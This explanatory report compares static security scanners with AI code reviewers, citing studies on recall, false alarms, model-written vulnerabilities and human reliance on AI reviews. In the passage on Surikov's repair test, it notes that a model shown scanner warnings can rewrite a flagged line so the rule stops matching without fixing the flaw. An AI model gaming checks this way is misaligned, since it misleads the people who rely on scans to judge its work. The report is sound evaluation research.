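Some flaws look much the same in every program, such as a call to MD5 for storing passwords, a secret key typed into the code, or user input inside a database command. Other flaws depend on what the program is for. Here is a function that shows a customer an invoice:

```python
def get_invoice(request, database):
    invoice_id = request.args["id"]
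    return database.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (invoice_id,))
```

The code passes the ID separately from the SQL query, so there is no SQL injection. But any customer who changes the number in the web address can read somebody else's invoice. The same three lines would be correct if the table held public product descriptions. Nothing in the code indicates that invoices are private, so a general rule can't distinguish the two cases.

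A team that knows its invoices are private can write its own rule, such as requiring every query on `invoices` to also include the logged-in customer's ID. The analyser can then check for this, but someone has to notice the need for the rule first. Similarly, an analyser could follow the negative number of days in the vacation experiment from the user to the calculation, but no standard rule would list multiplication as a sink, because multiplication isn't generally dangerous.

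Andrew Wesie, the chief technology officer of the security company Theori, says in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that well-documented kinds of vulnerability need less context to find and fix, and that models still struggle with flaws that require an understanding of the whole system. His example is a server that an attacker can overload. Spotting that flaw requires knowing how many requests per second the server should expect, and that number often isn't in the code.

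### Both methods on the `/safedir` function

The `/safedir` function checks that an absolute path begins with `/safedir`, then opens the file. A path such as `/safedir_old/file` also passes this check. A pattern rule could catch that flaw by flagging any `startswith` check on a path where the permitted directory lacks a final slash. Adding the slash would remove the warning, but a symbolic link inside `/safedir` could still lead to a file outside it. Catching that flaw takes another rule, such as one that flags `abspath` where `realpath` would be safer. This rule would also raise false alarms in the many programs where no attacker can create a link.

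For data-flow analysis, the sink is `open` and the source is wherever `path` comes from. If the analyser sees only this function, it can't know whether `path` comes from a website visitor or from a fixed list inside the program. Even with the rest of the program available, the result depends on what the rules accept as a sanitiser:

| Version of the function | Rules accept a prefix check or `commonpath` | Rules accept no check at all |
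|---|---|---|
| No check on the path | warns, rightly | warns, rightly |
| Prefix check on the absolute path (the original) | no warning, wrongly | warns, rightly |
| `realpath` and `commonpath` | no warning, rightly | warns, wrongly |

A stricter set of rules that accepted only `realpath` together with `commonpath` would get all three right. But it would also flag code that used `realpath` and a prefix check with the final slash, which is safe. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to choose which mistakes reviewers will have to deal with.

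### How much scanners find

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, compared four ways of finding vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. One was to run two static scanners over the source. The other three were forms of penetration testing, which means attacking the running program. In exploratory testing, 62 students attacked it however they liked. In systematic testing, people worked through 131 prepared test cases. In automated testing, two tools generated the attacks.

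| Method | Vulnerabilities found | More severe ones | Found by no other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Automated testing | 23 | 17 | 13 |

The scanners found by far the most vulnerabilities, but fewer severe ones than the students did. They found 43% of the 329 severe vulnerabilities that the four methods found between them. Their true recall can only be lower, because all four methods must have missed some severe vulnerabilities.

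The scanners found only one of the 211 vulnerabilities that the other methods found between them. This may be partly because of how vulnerabilities were counted. The scanners reported 233 separate functions that left a program open to cross-site request forgery, whereas an automated attack tool reported a similar weakness once. Still, neither scanning nor testing was a substitute for the other on this system.

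The four methods together found 184 injection flaws. One of the two scanners found 58 of them, and the other, SonarQube, found none. A team using only SonarQube with the same rules would have received no warnings about injection.

Elder and colleagues judged only 20 of the scanners' 962 warnings to be wrong, a precision (share of warnings that are right) of 98%. The earlier study that they repeated, by Austin and colleagues, had used an older scanner on three other medical-records systems, with a precision of 2% to 26%. Scanners had probably improved, but the two studies also tested different programs. A correct warning isn't always important, since more than four-fifths of the vulnerabilities that the scanners found were less severe.

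One unsuitable rule can cause most of a tool's false alarms. One of the automated attack tools raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false. Its check for path traversal, the kind of flaw in the `/safedir` function, produced 2,484 of the false alerts and found no real path traversals. Without that check, the tool's precision would have risen from 9% to 69%.

### Scanning changes instead of whole programs

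Elder and colleagues scanned a finished system, but reviewers look at changes. In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (2024), Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues ran five scanners on 815 commits that contributed to 319 known vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects. The best single scanner, Flawfinder, raised a warning in at least one vulnerable function in 52% of the commits, and all five together did so in 78%.

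Those percentages overstate how many vulnerabilities the scanners found. At least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. A scanner that warns about a risky copy command on one line of a function gets credit even if the vulnerability is a missing check ten lines below. The 98% precision on OpenMRS is consistent with this, because Elder and colleagues counted a warning as right if it described any genuine weakness, while Charoenwet and colleagues asked whether it concerned the vulnerability that the commit had helped to create.

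The researchers could use only commits that compiled, and they included only projects with a standard way of building the program. Scanners might do better or worse on other code.

Warnings can also help reviewers decide where to start. The median commit in the sample changed six functions with 531 lines, and only one of the six was vulnerable. Charoenwet and colleagues calculated the effect of reading the functions with warnings first and stopping after a quarter of the changed lines. Recall rose by up to 5.6% and precision by up to 12%, and the reviewer read up to 13% less non-vulnerable code before reaching a vulnerable function. The gains are modest, and the calculation assumes that a reviewer who reads a vulnerable function recognises the flaw, which most reviewers often failed to do in the experiments with planted vulnerabilities.

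Waiting for the scanner shouldn't delay review much, as the average scan took between 20 seconds and 45 minutes depending on the tool.

Much of the debate about scanners has been about false alarms. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, point out that researchers have paid less attention to the flaws that scanners miss. Vendors do publish detection rates. In Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun reports that its tool found 88% of the vulnerabilities planted in four applications, and that its lead over pattern-based scanners was largest on logic flaws. This is consistent with pattern-based scanners matching the form of code rather than its meaning, but DryRun chose the test and sells the tool.

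### What people do with warnings

A scanner's warning is more specific than the warnings in the planted-vulnerability experiments because it identifies a line and a kind of flaw. It should probably make a reviewer more likely to catch that flaw, if the reviewer believes the warning and knows what to do about it.

In *Security Notifications in Static Analysis Tools*, Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) tested whether scanner messages help people choose the right repair for a vulnerability. They showed 132 people four Java samples, each with one vulnerability, and asked them to pick the correct fix. One group saw messages from SpotBugs, another saw messages from SonarQube, and a control group saw only the number of the faulty line.

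| What participants saw | Got at least one repair wrong |
|---|---|
| Line number only | 96% |
| SonarQube's messages | 86% |
| SpotBugs' messages | 67% |

Only the SpotBugs group did significantly better than the control group. Most of its gain came from a sample that logged sensitive data, the same kind of flaw as the logged password in the registration experiment. A good message can help, but two-thirds of those who got the better messages still chose at least one wrong repair. People with more software development experience chose correctly more often, although in the review experiments experience had predicted little about who found flaws.

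Because every group knew where the flaw was, this experiment doesn't show whether warnings help reviewers find flaws. Controlled evidence on that is scarce. Rabbi and colleagues' comparison of Semgrep alerts with projects' decisions doesn't answer the question either, because the researchers ran Semgrep themselves afterwards and reviewers may never have seen the alerts.

Reports from companies suggest that programmers misunderstand many warnings. Tahaei and colleagues cite a study at Google in which 75% of the bugs that programmers reported in a scanner were actually misunderstandings of its messages. In another study, programmers at Microsoft complained most about analysers' unsuitable default rules, ahead of bad messages.

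Every warning also takes someone's time. In *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues describe how hard it is to judge whether a rule at Amazon is worth that time. Counting warnings favours rules that raise too many, and counting how often programmers fix the problem favours rules that are easy to satisfy. They propose counting the places where a rule applies and the code already follows it, to see whether programmers have learned the rule.

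Many programmers never see a scanner's warnings because they don't use one. In *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,003 developers and found that 204 used a security scanner. Of those, 59% used only one and 54% hadn't configured the tool. Because the two scanners performed so differently on OpenMRS, relying on one with its default settings can miss a whole class of flaws.

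### Whether a clean scan lowers attention

A scan without warnings could lead reviewers to read less carefully and miss flaws for which the scanner has no rule. There is little controlled evidence on this either, though in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some people who missed a silent defect had relied entirely on automatic checks they knew were incomplete. But those checks tested function, and people may treat a security scan differently.

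Suppose that reviewers find 50 of 100 flawed changes without a scanner. A scanner correctly flags 20 of the 100, and reviewers act on all of those warnings. If they review the other 80 as carefully as before, they find 40 of them, for a total of 60. If they are less careful and find only 30 of the 80, the total falls back to 50. In this example, using the scanner would do harm if recall on the changes with a clean report fell from 50% to below 37.5%.

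If the scanner correctly flagged 50 of the 100 changes, using it would never do worse than having no scanner, even if nobody read the rest. A false sense of safety can therefore do more harm to a team whose scanner has low recall.

An experiment could settle the question by giving the same flawed change to four groups of reviewers: one with no scan, one with a warning on the flaw, one with a warning on something else, and one with a clean report. Comparing the clean-report group with the no-scan group would show whether a clean report lowers recall, and comparing the irrelevant-warning group with the no-scan group would show whether irrelevant warnings distract reviewers. Charoenwet and colleagues' results suggest that such warnings are common.

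### Why scanners are the usual yardstick for model-written code

Researchers mostly use scanners to measure how often models write vulnerable code. Sandoval and colleagues found that reading code by hand is slow. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) says static tools are common in security research because of their low cost and ease of use, and recommends running several because each finds different problems. The study used CodeQL on all the code and added a scanner suited to each language.

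What such a study measures is the share of programs that the scanner flags:

share flagged = share vulnerable × recall + share sound × false alarm rate

Suppose two studies scan the same 100 model-written programs, 40 of which are vulnerable. The first uses a scanner with narrow rules, a recall of 0.4 and a false alarm rate of 5%. The scanner flags 16 vulnerable programs and 3 sound ones, so the study reports that 19% of the programs are vulnerable. The second uses a scanner with broad rules, a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 30%. This scanner flags 32 vulnerable programs and 18 sound ones, so the study reports 50%.

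Published estimates of how often model-written code contains security flaws vary widely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites one study in which 45% of samples failed a security test and another that found detectable flaws in 12.1% of files attributed to AI tools on GitHub. In Surikov's test, four of Anthropic's Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 requests, and the scanners CodeQL and Bandit flagged between 46% (Opus 4.8) and 69% (Haiku 4.5) of each model's programs. The estimates depend on the code tested as well as the scanners used. Surikov took his requests from a collection meant to provoke particular flaws, and chose them partly because the two scanners could detect those flaws.

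Using the same scanner to guide repairs and to evaluate them can also overstate the improvement. When Surikov had the models repair their code, the number of warnings fell by 42% if the models hadn't been shown the scanners' warnings and by 57% if they had. Some of the extra improvement may be real, but a model that knows which line triggered a rule can also rewrite the line so that the rule no longer matches, without fixing the flaw. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a kind of flaw that the scanners hadn't reported before.

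### Veracode's tests of more than 100 models

Veracode, a company that sells security scanning, publishes the best-known of these estimates. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) explains the method. Each model completes 80 functions, each from a comment describing what the function should do. The tasks cover four programming languages and four kinds of flaw, with five tasks for each combination, and every function can be written safely or unsafely. The prompts don't mention security. Veracode then runs its own scanner on the results.

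Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that models passed 56% of these tasks on average, compared with 55% in Veracode's first report. Among the latest models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%.

| Kind of flaw | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection (forging entries in a log file) | 12% |

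The average reflects the choice of flaws more than it reflects models' code in general. If Veracode had tested only cryptography and SQL injection, it would have reported 85%, and with only the other two it would have reported about 14%. The published average is also slightly inconsistent with the four rates. Each kind of flaw has the same number of tasks, so the average should be 49%. Veracode may have calculated the figures over different groups of models.

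Every task behind the 44% failure rate gave the model a chance to introduce a flaw, whereas much ordinary code never handles untrusted data, so the rate does not mean that 44% of model-written code is vulnerable. Veracode's comparisons over time are more useful than the rate itself because it has kept the same kind of test. If its scanner made similar mistakes each time, the lack of improvement is probably real for these four flaws.

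### Theori's test of 28 applications

Theori's test in July 2026, described in Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, produced a very different list of flaws. Theori had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 27 small applications, some from a careful specification and some from a casual request for a message board. It also had a model rewrite a large existing website system to make it more secure, then scanned all 28 with Xint, its own AI-based product.

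The scans produced 8,827 detections, and merging duplicates reduced these to 513. Theori then checked the 513 and discarded 79 (15%), leaving 434. It's less clear how firmly Theori confirmed those 434, because its report describes them in one place as proven exploitable and in another as checked against the code without running live exploits.

| Kind of flaw | 27 new applications (196 flaws) | Rewritten system (238 flaws) |
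|---|---|---|
| Server that an attacker can overload | 71 | 22 |
| Users can reach data or actions they shouldn't | 22 | 66 |
| Cross-site scripting and similar injection | 3 | 32 |

Injection flaws were rare in the new applications, though Theori had expected them everywhere. The models mostly passed values to the database separately from the query and cleaned users' input without being asked. Injection was more common in the rewritten system, but still much less common than missing permission checks.

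Cross-site scripting was nearly absent from Theori's new applications, while models failed 85% of Veracode's tasks on it. This is probably partly because Veracode's models completed single functions designed around that flaw, whereas Theori's could choose how to build the whole application. The scanners may also use different criteria. Veracode tested for four kinds of flaw, which don't include missing permission checks or servers that are easy to overload. Those two made up 181 of Theori's 434 findings.

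Theori had no applications written by people for comparison, scanned each application once, and can't know how many flaws Xint missed. It also sells Xint, and its claim that traditional scanners are wrong 70% to 80% of the time doesn't fit the results on OpenMRS. The clearest pattern in its data is that missing permission checks made up 11% of the flaws in the small applications and 28% in the large one. Theori scanned only one large application, so the difference could be peculiar to it. But permission rules in a large application can span hundreds of entry points, and a general scanner has no pattern for them, so reviewers of such applications have good reason to check permissions by hand.

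## AI reviewers as aids to human reviewers

A general scanner can't detect that `get_invoice` shows invoices to the wrong customers. A language model might, because its training text includes a great deal about invoices and websites that leaked them. Models now review many changes alongside people, including most pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### How a model reviews a change

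The simplest AI reviewer receives the diff and an instruction to look for problems, then returns comments. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such tools from agent reviewers, which can also look up other parts of the project, run its development tools and check a suspected problem before commenting.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe a reviewer of intermediate ability, which Airbnb runs on its own pull requests. The model gets the diff and can read files, list directories and search for file names, for up to 60 rounds. It can't run the code. It then returns a list of findings and leaves out any in which its stated confidence is below 0.7. For `get_invoice`, such a reviewer might open a neighbouring function, see that it also checks the customer's ID, and return a finding like this one, written as an illustration:

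| Part of the finding | Content |
|---|---|
| Place | `invoices.py`, lines 2–3 |
| Problem | a customer can read anyone's invoice by changing the ID in the address |
| Repair | also require the logged-in customer's ID in the query |
| Severity | high |

This finding didn't require anyone to write a rule about invoices, but models are less consistent than rule-based scanners, which apply their rules every time. In three of the Airbnb cases, GPT-5.5 read a file that loaded data with a well-known unsafe default setting, which can let an attacker run code on the server, and reported nothing. A simple pattern rule would have flagged that call in all three.

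A model's findings also vary from one run to the next. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), pairs of reviews by the same model shared only 52.2% of their combined findings. Merging several reviews can therefore help. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment on 1,000 pull requests in which merging raised the F1 score by up to 44%. F1 combines recall with the share of findings that are correct.

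### Recall and false alarms

Models have become much better at finding vulnerabilities in short pieces of code. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* used 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# that ChatGPT had written for developers. Running several scanners and checking the warnings by hand confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. The study then tested whether newer models could find and repair them, once in October 2024 and again in September 2025. Because scanners had picked out the flaws, the set leaves out those that no scanner has a rule for, where an AI reviewer would add most.

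The Airbnb vulnerabilities are a harder test. For functional bugs, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) assembled 1,800 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and two private ones. Human reviewers had caught some of the bugs before the change was merged, and others were discovered only afterwards. The benchmark counted a bug as found if it appeared in the agent's top five comments.

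| Flaws | Reviewer | Recall | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code | GPT-4o, 2024 | about 50% | none |
| The same | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 79–82% | models reported several flaws in one harmless line |
| Airbnb vulnerabilities, seen in pull requests | GPT-5.5 | 52% | not measured |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | not measured |
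| The same | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% | not measured |
| Bugs caught by people before merging | Claude Opus 5 | 80% | top five comments only |
| Bugs found by people after merging | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | top five comments only |

The Airbnb models are newer than those tested in 2025 but found a smaller share of the flaws, so the difficulty of the flaws and the instructions matter at least as much as the model's age. The differences between the Airbnb models are uncertain because each model ran only once on 40 cases. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is statistically significant. Opus 4.7 missed some flaws because it didn't investigate. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, it opened no files and reported nothing, mostly because the change was small, such as a single altered parameter.

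*CR-Bench* (2026) found that review agents tend either to comment sparingly and miss serious flaws, or to find more flaws but bury them in unhelpful comments. Its successor, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), scores agents both on whether they find a known defect and on the share of their comments that a programmer could act on. Most of the measurements in the table don't include that share.

### Alerts on developers' own projects

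Precision can fall sharply when a tool is used outside a benchmark. Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, built an editor extension in which a small model flagged suspicious code and GPT-4 confirmed or dropped each alert. On a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Python projects, 80% of the extension's alerts were correct and it found 32% of the flaws.

Seventeen professional developers at Microsoft, with a median of 11 years' experience, then ran the extension on code they were working on. They commented on 51 alerts and 24 suggested repairs, and considered 18% of the alerts and 25% of the repairs useful without significant problems. Of the alerts, 51% were wrong because the extension lacked context, and 31% because it flagged a harmless pattern as a flaw.

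In one case the tool warned that a function might send users to a malicious website, but the developer knew there was no danger because the address came from a database that only the company could change. Many of the tool's repairs would have worked but didn't suit the project. For example, one developer wanted to reuse the team's own function for cleaning input, or just check that a room's ID was a number, but the tool had written something more elaborate.

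Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the drop in precision to missing context and to the programming languages involved. Most participants worked in C# or TypeScript, which made up only 6% of the training data. Precision probably also fell because vulnerable code is much less common in ordinary projects than in benchmarks.

Newer models can read more of the project, which should remove some of these errors. But some of the missing information was never written down. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers who use AI review, 32% attributed wrong feedback to the AI's lack of this unwritten knowledge about the project. The most common complaint was incomplete comments, which 54% encountered at least half the time.

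### Reviewers who start from an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested directly whether an AI review helps a person find more. They planted 48 flaws in small Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. Most were faults of structure or documentation, and only 22% of the flaws in Java and 36% of those in Python affected what the program did. The 29 participants, nearly all professional developers, completed 72 reviews in three conditions:

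- **Manual.** The reviewer started from nothing.
- **AI review.** The reviewer started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could keep, change, delete or add comments.
- **Perfect review.** The reviewer started from a review that named every planted flaw. The researchers had written it and had ChatGPT reword it, but they told participants that it was automatic.

| | Manual | AI review | Perfect review |
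|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The AI reviews identified 42% of the planted flaws on average. People found half of the flaws without help, so if they had kept the ones in the AI reviews and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. With the AI reviews they reached 50%, which implies that they found roughly one in seven of the flaws that ChatGPT missed. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and the flaws that ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find. One of those flaws was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

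Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the places the AI had marked. The line counts support this, since reviewers with an AI review each reported more problems but together commented on fewer parts of the code. That is a disadvantage for teams that rely on several reviewers, because reviewers who start from the same AI review are more likely to look in the same places.

The experiment is too small to show that AI reviews don't help. The regression is consistent with an AI review halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted flaw, so recall could plausibly have fallen from 50% to 33% or risen to 67%. GPT-4 is also a much weaker reviewer than the models of 2026. The perfect review gives some idea of what a better AI review would do. People kept its comments and still added more than five problems of their own, but they saved no time, because they had to read and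 check each comment. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

### Before the person looks, or after

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has finished, so that it can't influence where they look for problems. They didn't test this order, and developers may not want it. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson (2025) built two versions of a review assistant for the Swedish company WirelessCar. One presented a finished review at the start, and the other answered the reviewer's questions. Both searched the project for relevant material.

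Developers who tried both on real work generally preferred the review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The thesis measured developers' opinions of the tools, not how many bugs they found, so it doesn't contradict Tufano and colleagues. Developers may well prefer the version that narrows their search because it gives them less to do.

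A tool might serve both aims by first summarizing the change and then holding back its list of problems until the reviewer has commented. The developers at WirelessCar saw summaries of complex pull requests as a promising use of AI. But a summary can also mislead if it describes what the author meant the code to do rather than what it does.

Evidence on whether AI reviewers save time is mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers acted on 73.8% of an AI tool's comments, but *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) notes that pull requests in that study took longer to close. Extra comments lead to extra revisions, so the slower reviews may have been more useful.

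### When the same model writes and reviews

A model that misreads a request while writing code may misread it again while reviewing. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested this by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 review their own and each other's programs, then counting how many passed the tests before and after review.

| Written by | Reviewed by | Failing programs repaired | Passing programs broken |
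|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 gained a good deal from reviewing its own work, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Opus 4.7 gained nothing from its own review, as would happen if it missed the same errors when reviewing as when writing. But review by GPT-5.5 didn't help either, and broke more than four times as many of Opus 4.7's programs as it repaired. Opus 4.7 was the better programmer in this test, so the results may depend more on which model is stronger than on whether the reviewer and the author are different models.

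Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found four kinds of vulnerability that all three of their models consistently missed:

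- errors in business rules, and requests that could exhaust a server;
- outside libraries with known vulnerabilities;
- data fields that only staff should see;
- user input that passes through several services before it does harm.

The most common flaw in the 27 small applications that models wrote for Theori was also that an attacker could overload the server. A team that uses models both to write and to review code could therefore let many of these flaws through. AI tools can find them, as Theori did with an AI-based product. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also think their own instructions focused the models too much on missing permission checks. Better instructions won't help a model recognise staff-only fields if nothing in the project identifies them, so someone on the team has to know which fields those are.

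### Whether the person still adds anything

The bug benchmark helps estimate what a person adds, because it separates the bugs that people caught before merging from those they caught afterwards. If a project eventually discovers 100 bugs and its reviewers caught half of them before merging, the best agent would have found about 40 of those 50, and 32 of the 50 that the reviewers missed.

| Who reviews | Bugs caught before merging |
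|---|---|
| People alone | 50 |
| Agent alone | 72 |
| Both, with people searching as carefully as before | 82 |
| Both, with people checking only the agent's comments | 72 at most |

In this example, the person and the agent together find more bugs than either does alone, but the person adds only 10, and those are missed if the person stops searching. The estimate depends on the even split and leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. It may also overstate the agent's ability, because the agent's training data could have included the fixes for bugs in public projects. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested four review tools on other pull requests and found that their recall was only about 40%. It likewise found that people and agents raised different points. With an agent that weak, the person's search would matter much more.

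People can also help by rejecting false alarms. In 2024, teams of contractors and CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, but they reported fewer imaginary bugs. Rejecting a wrong comment also prevents the kind of damage GPT-5.5 did when it reviewed Opus 4.7's programs. To do this, reviewers need to know the code, such as where an address comes from, and those who don't tend to accept the comments they are given. Tufano and colleagues' participants kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 points ChatGPT raised.

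In open-source projects, people often seem to leave the search for problems to the agent. Zhong and colleagues analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. In reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, an agent typically posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. Before one bug fix was merged, a person replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me."

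These reviews were faster than reviews by people alone in two of the three groups of projects, but they scored no better on quality. The quality result is weak evidence about bugs, because Zhong and colleagues measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing descriptions. The warning sign that increased most was one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which happens automatically when an AI tool reviews everything.

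A person who gives a short reply may still have read the code. But one developer quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* worried that reviewers would assume the bot had caught any other problems. Even the best agent in the bug benchmark missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught.
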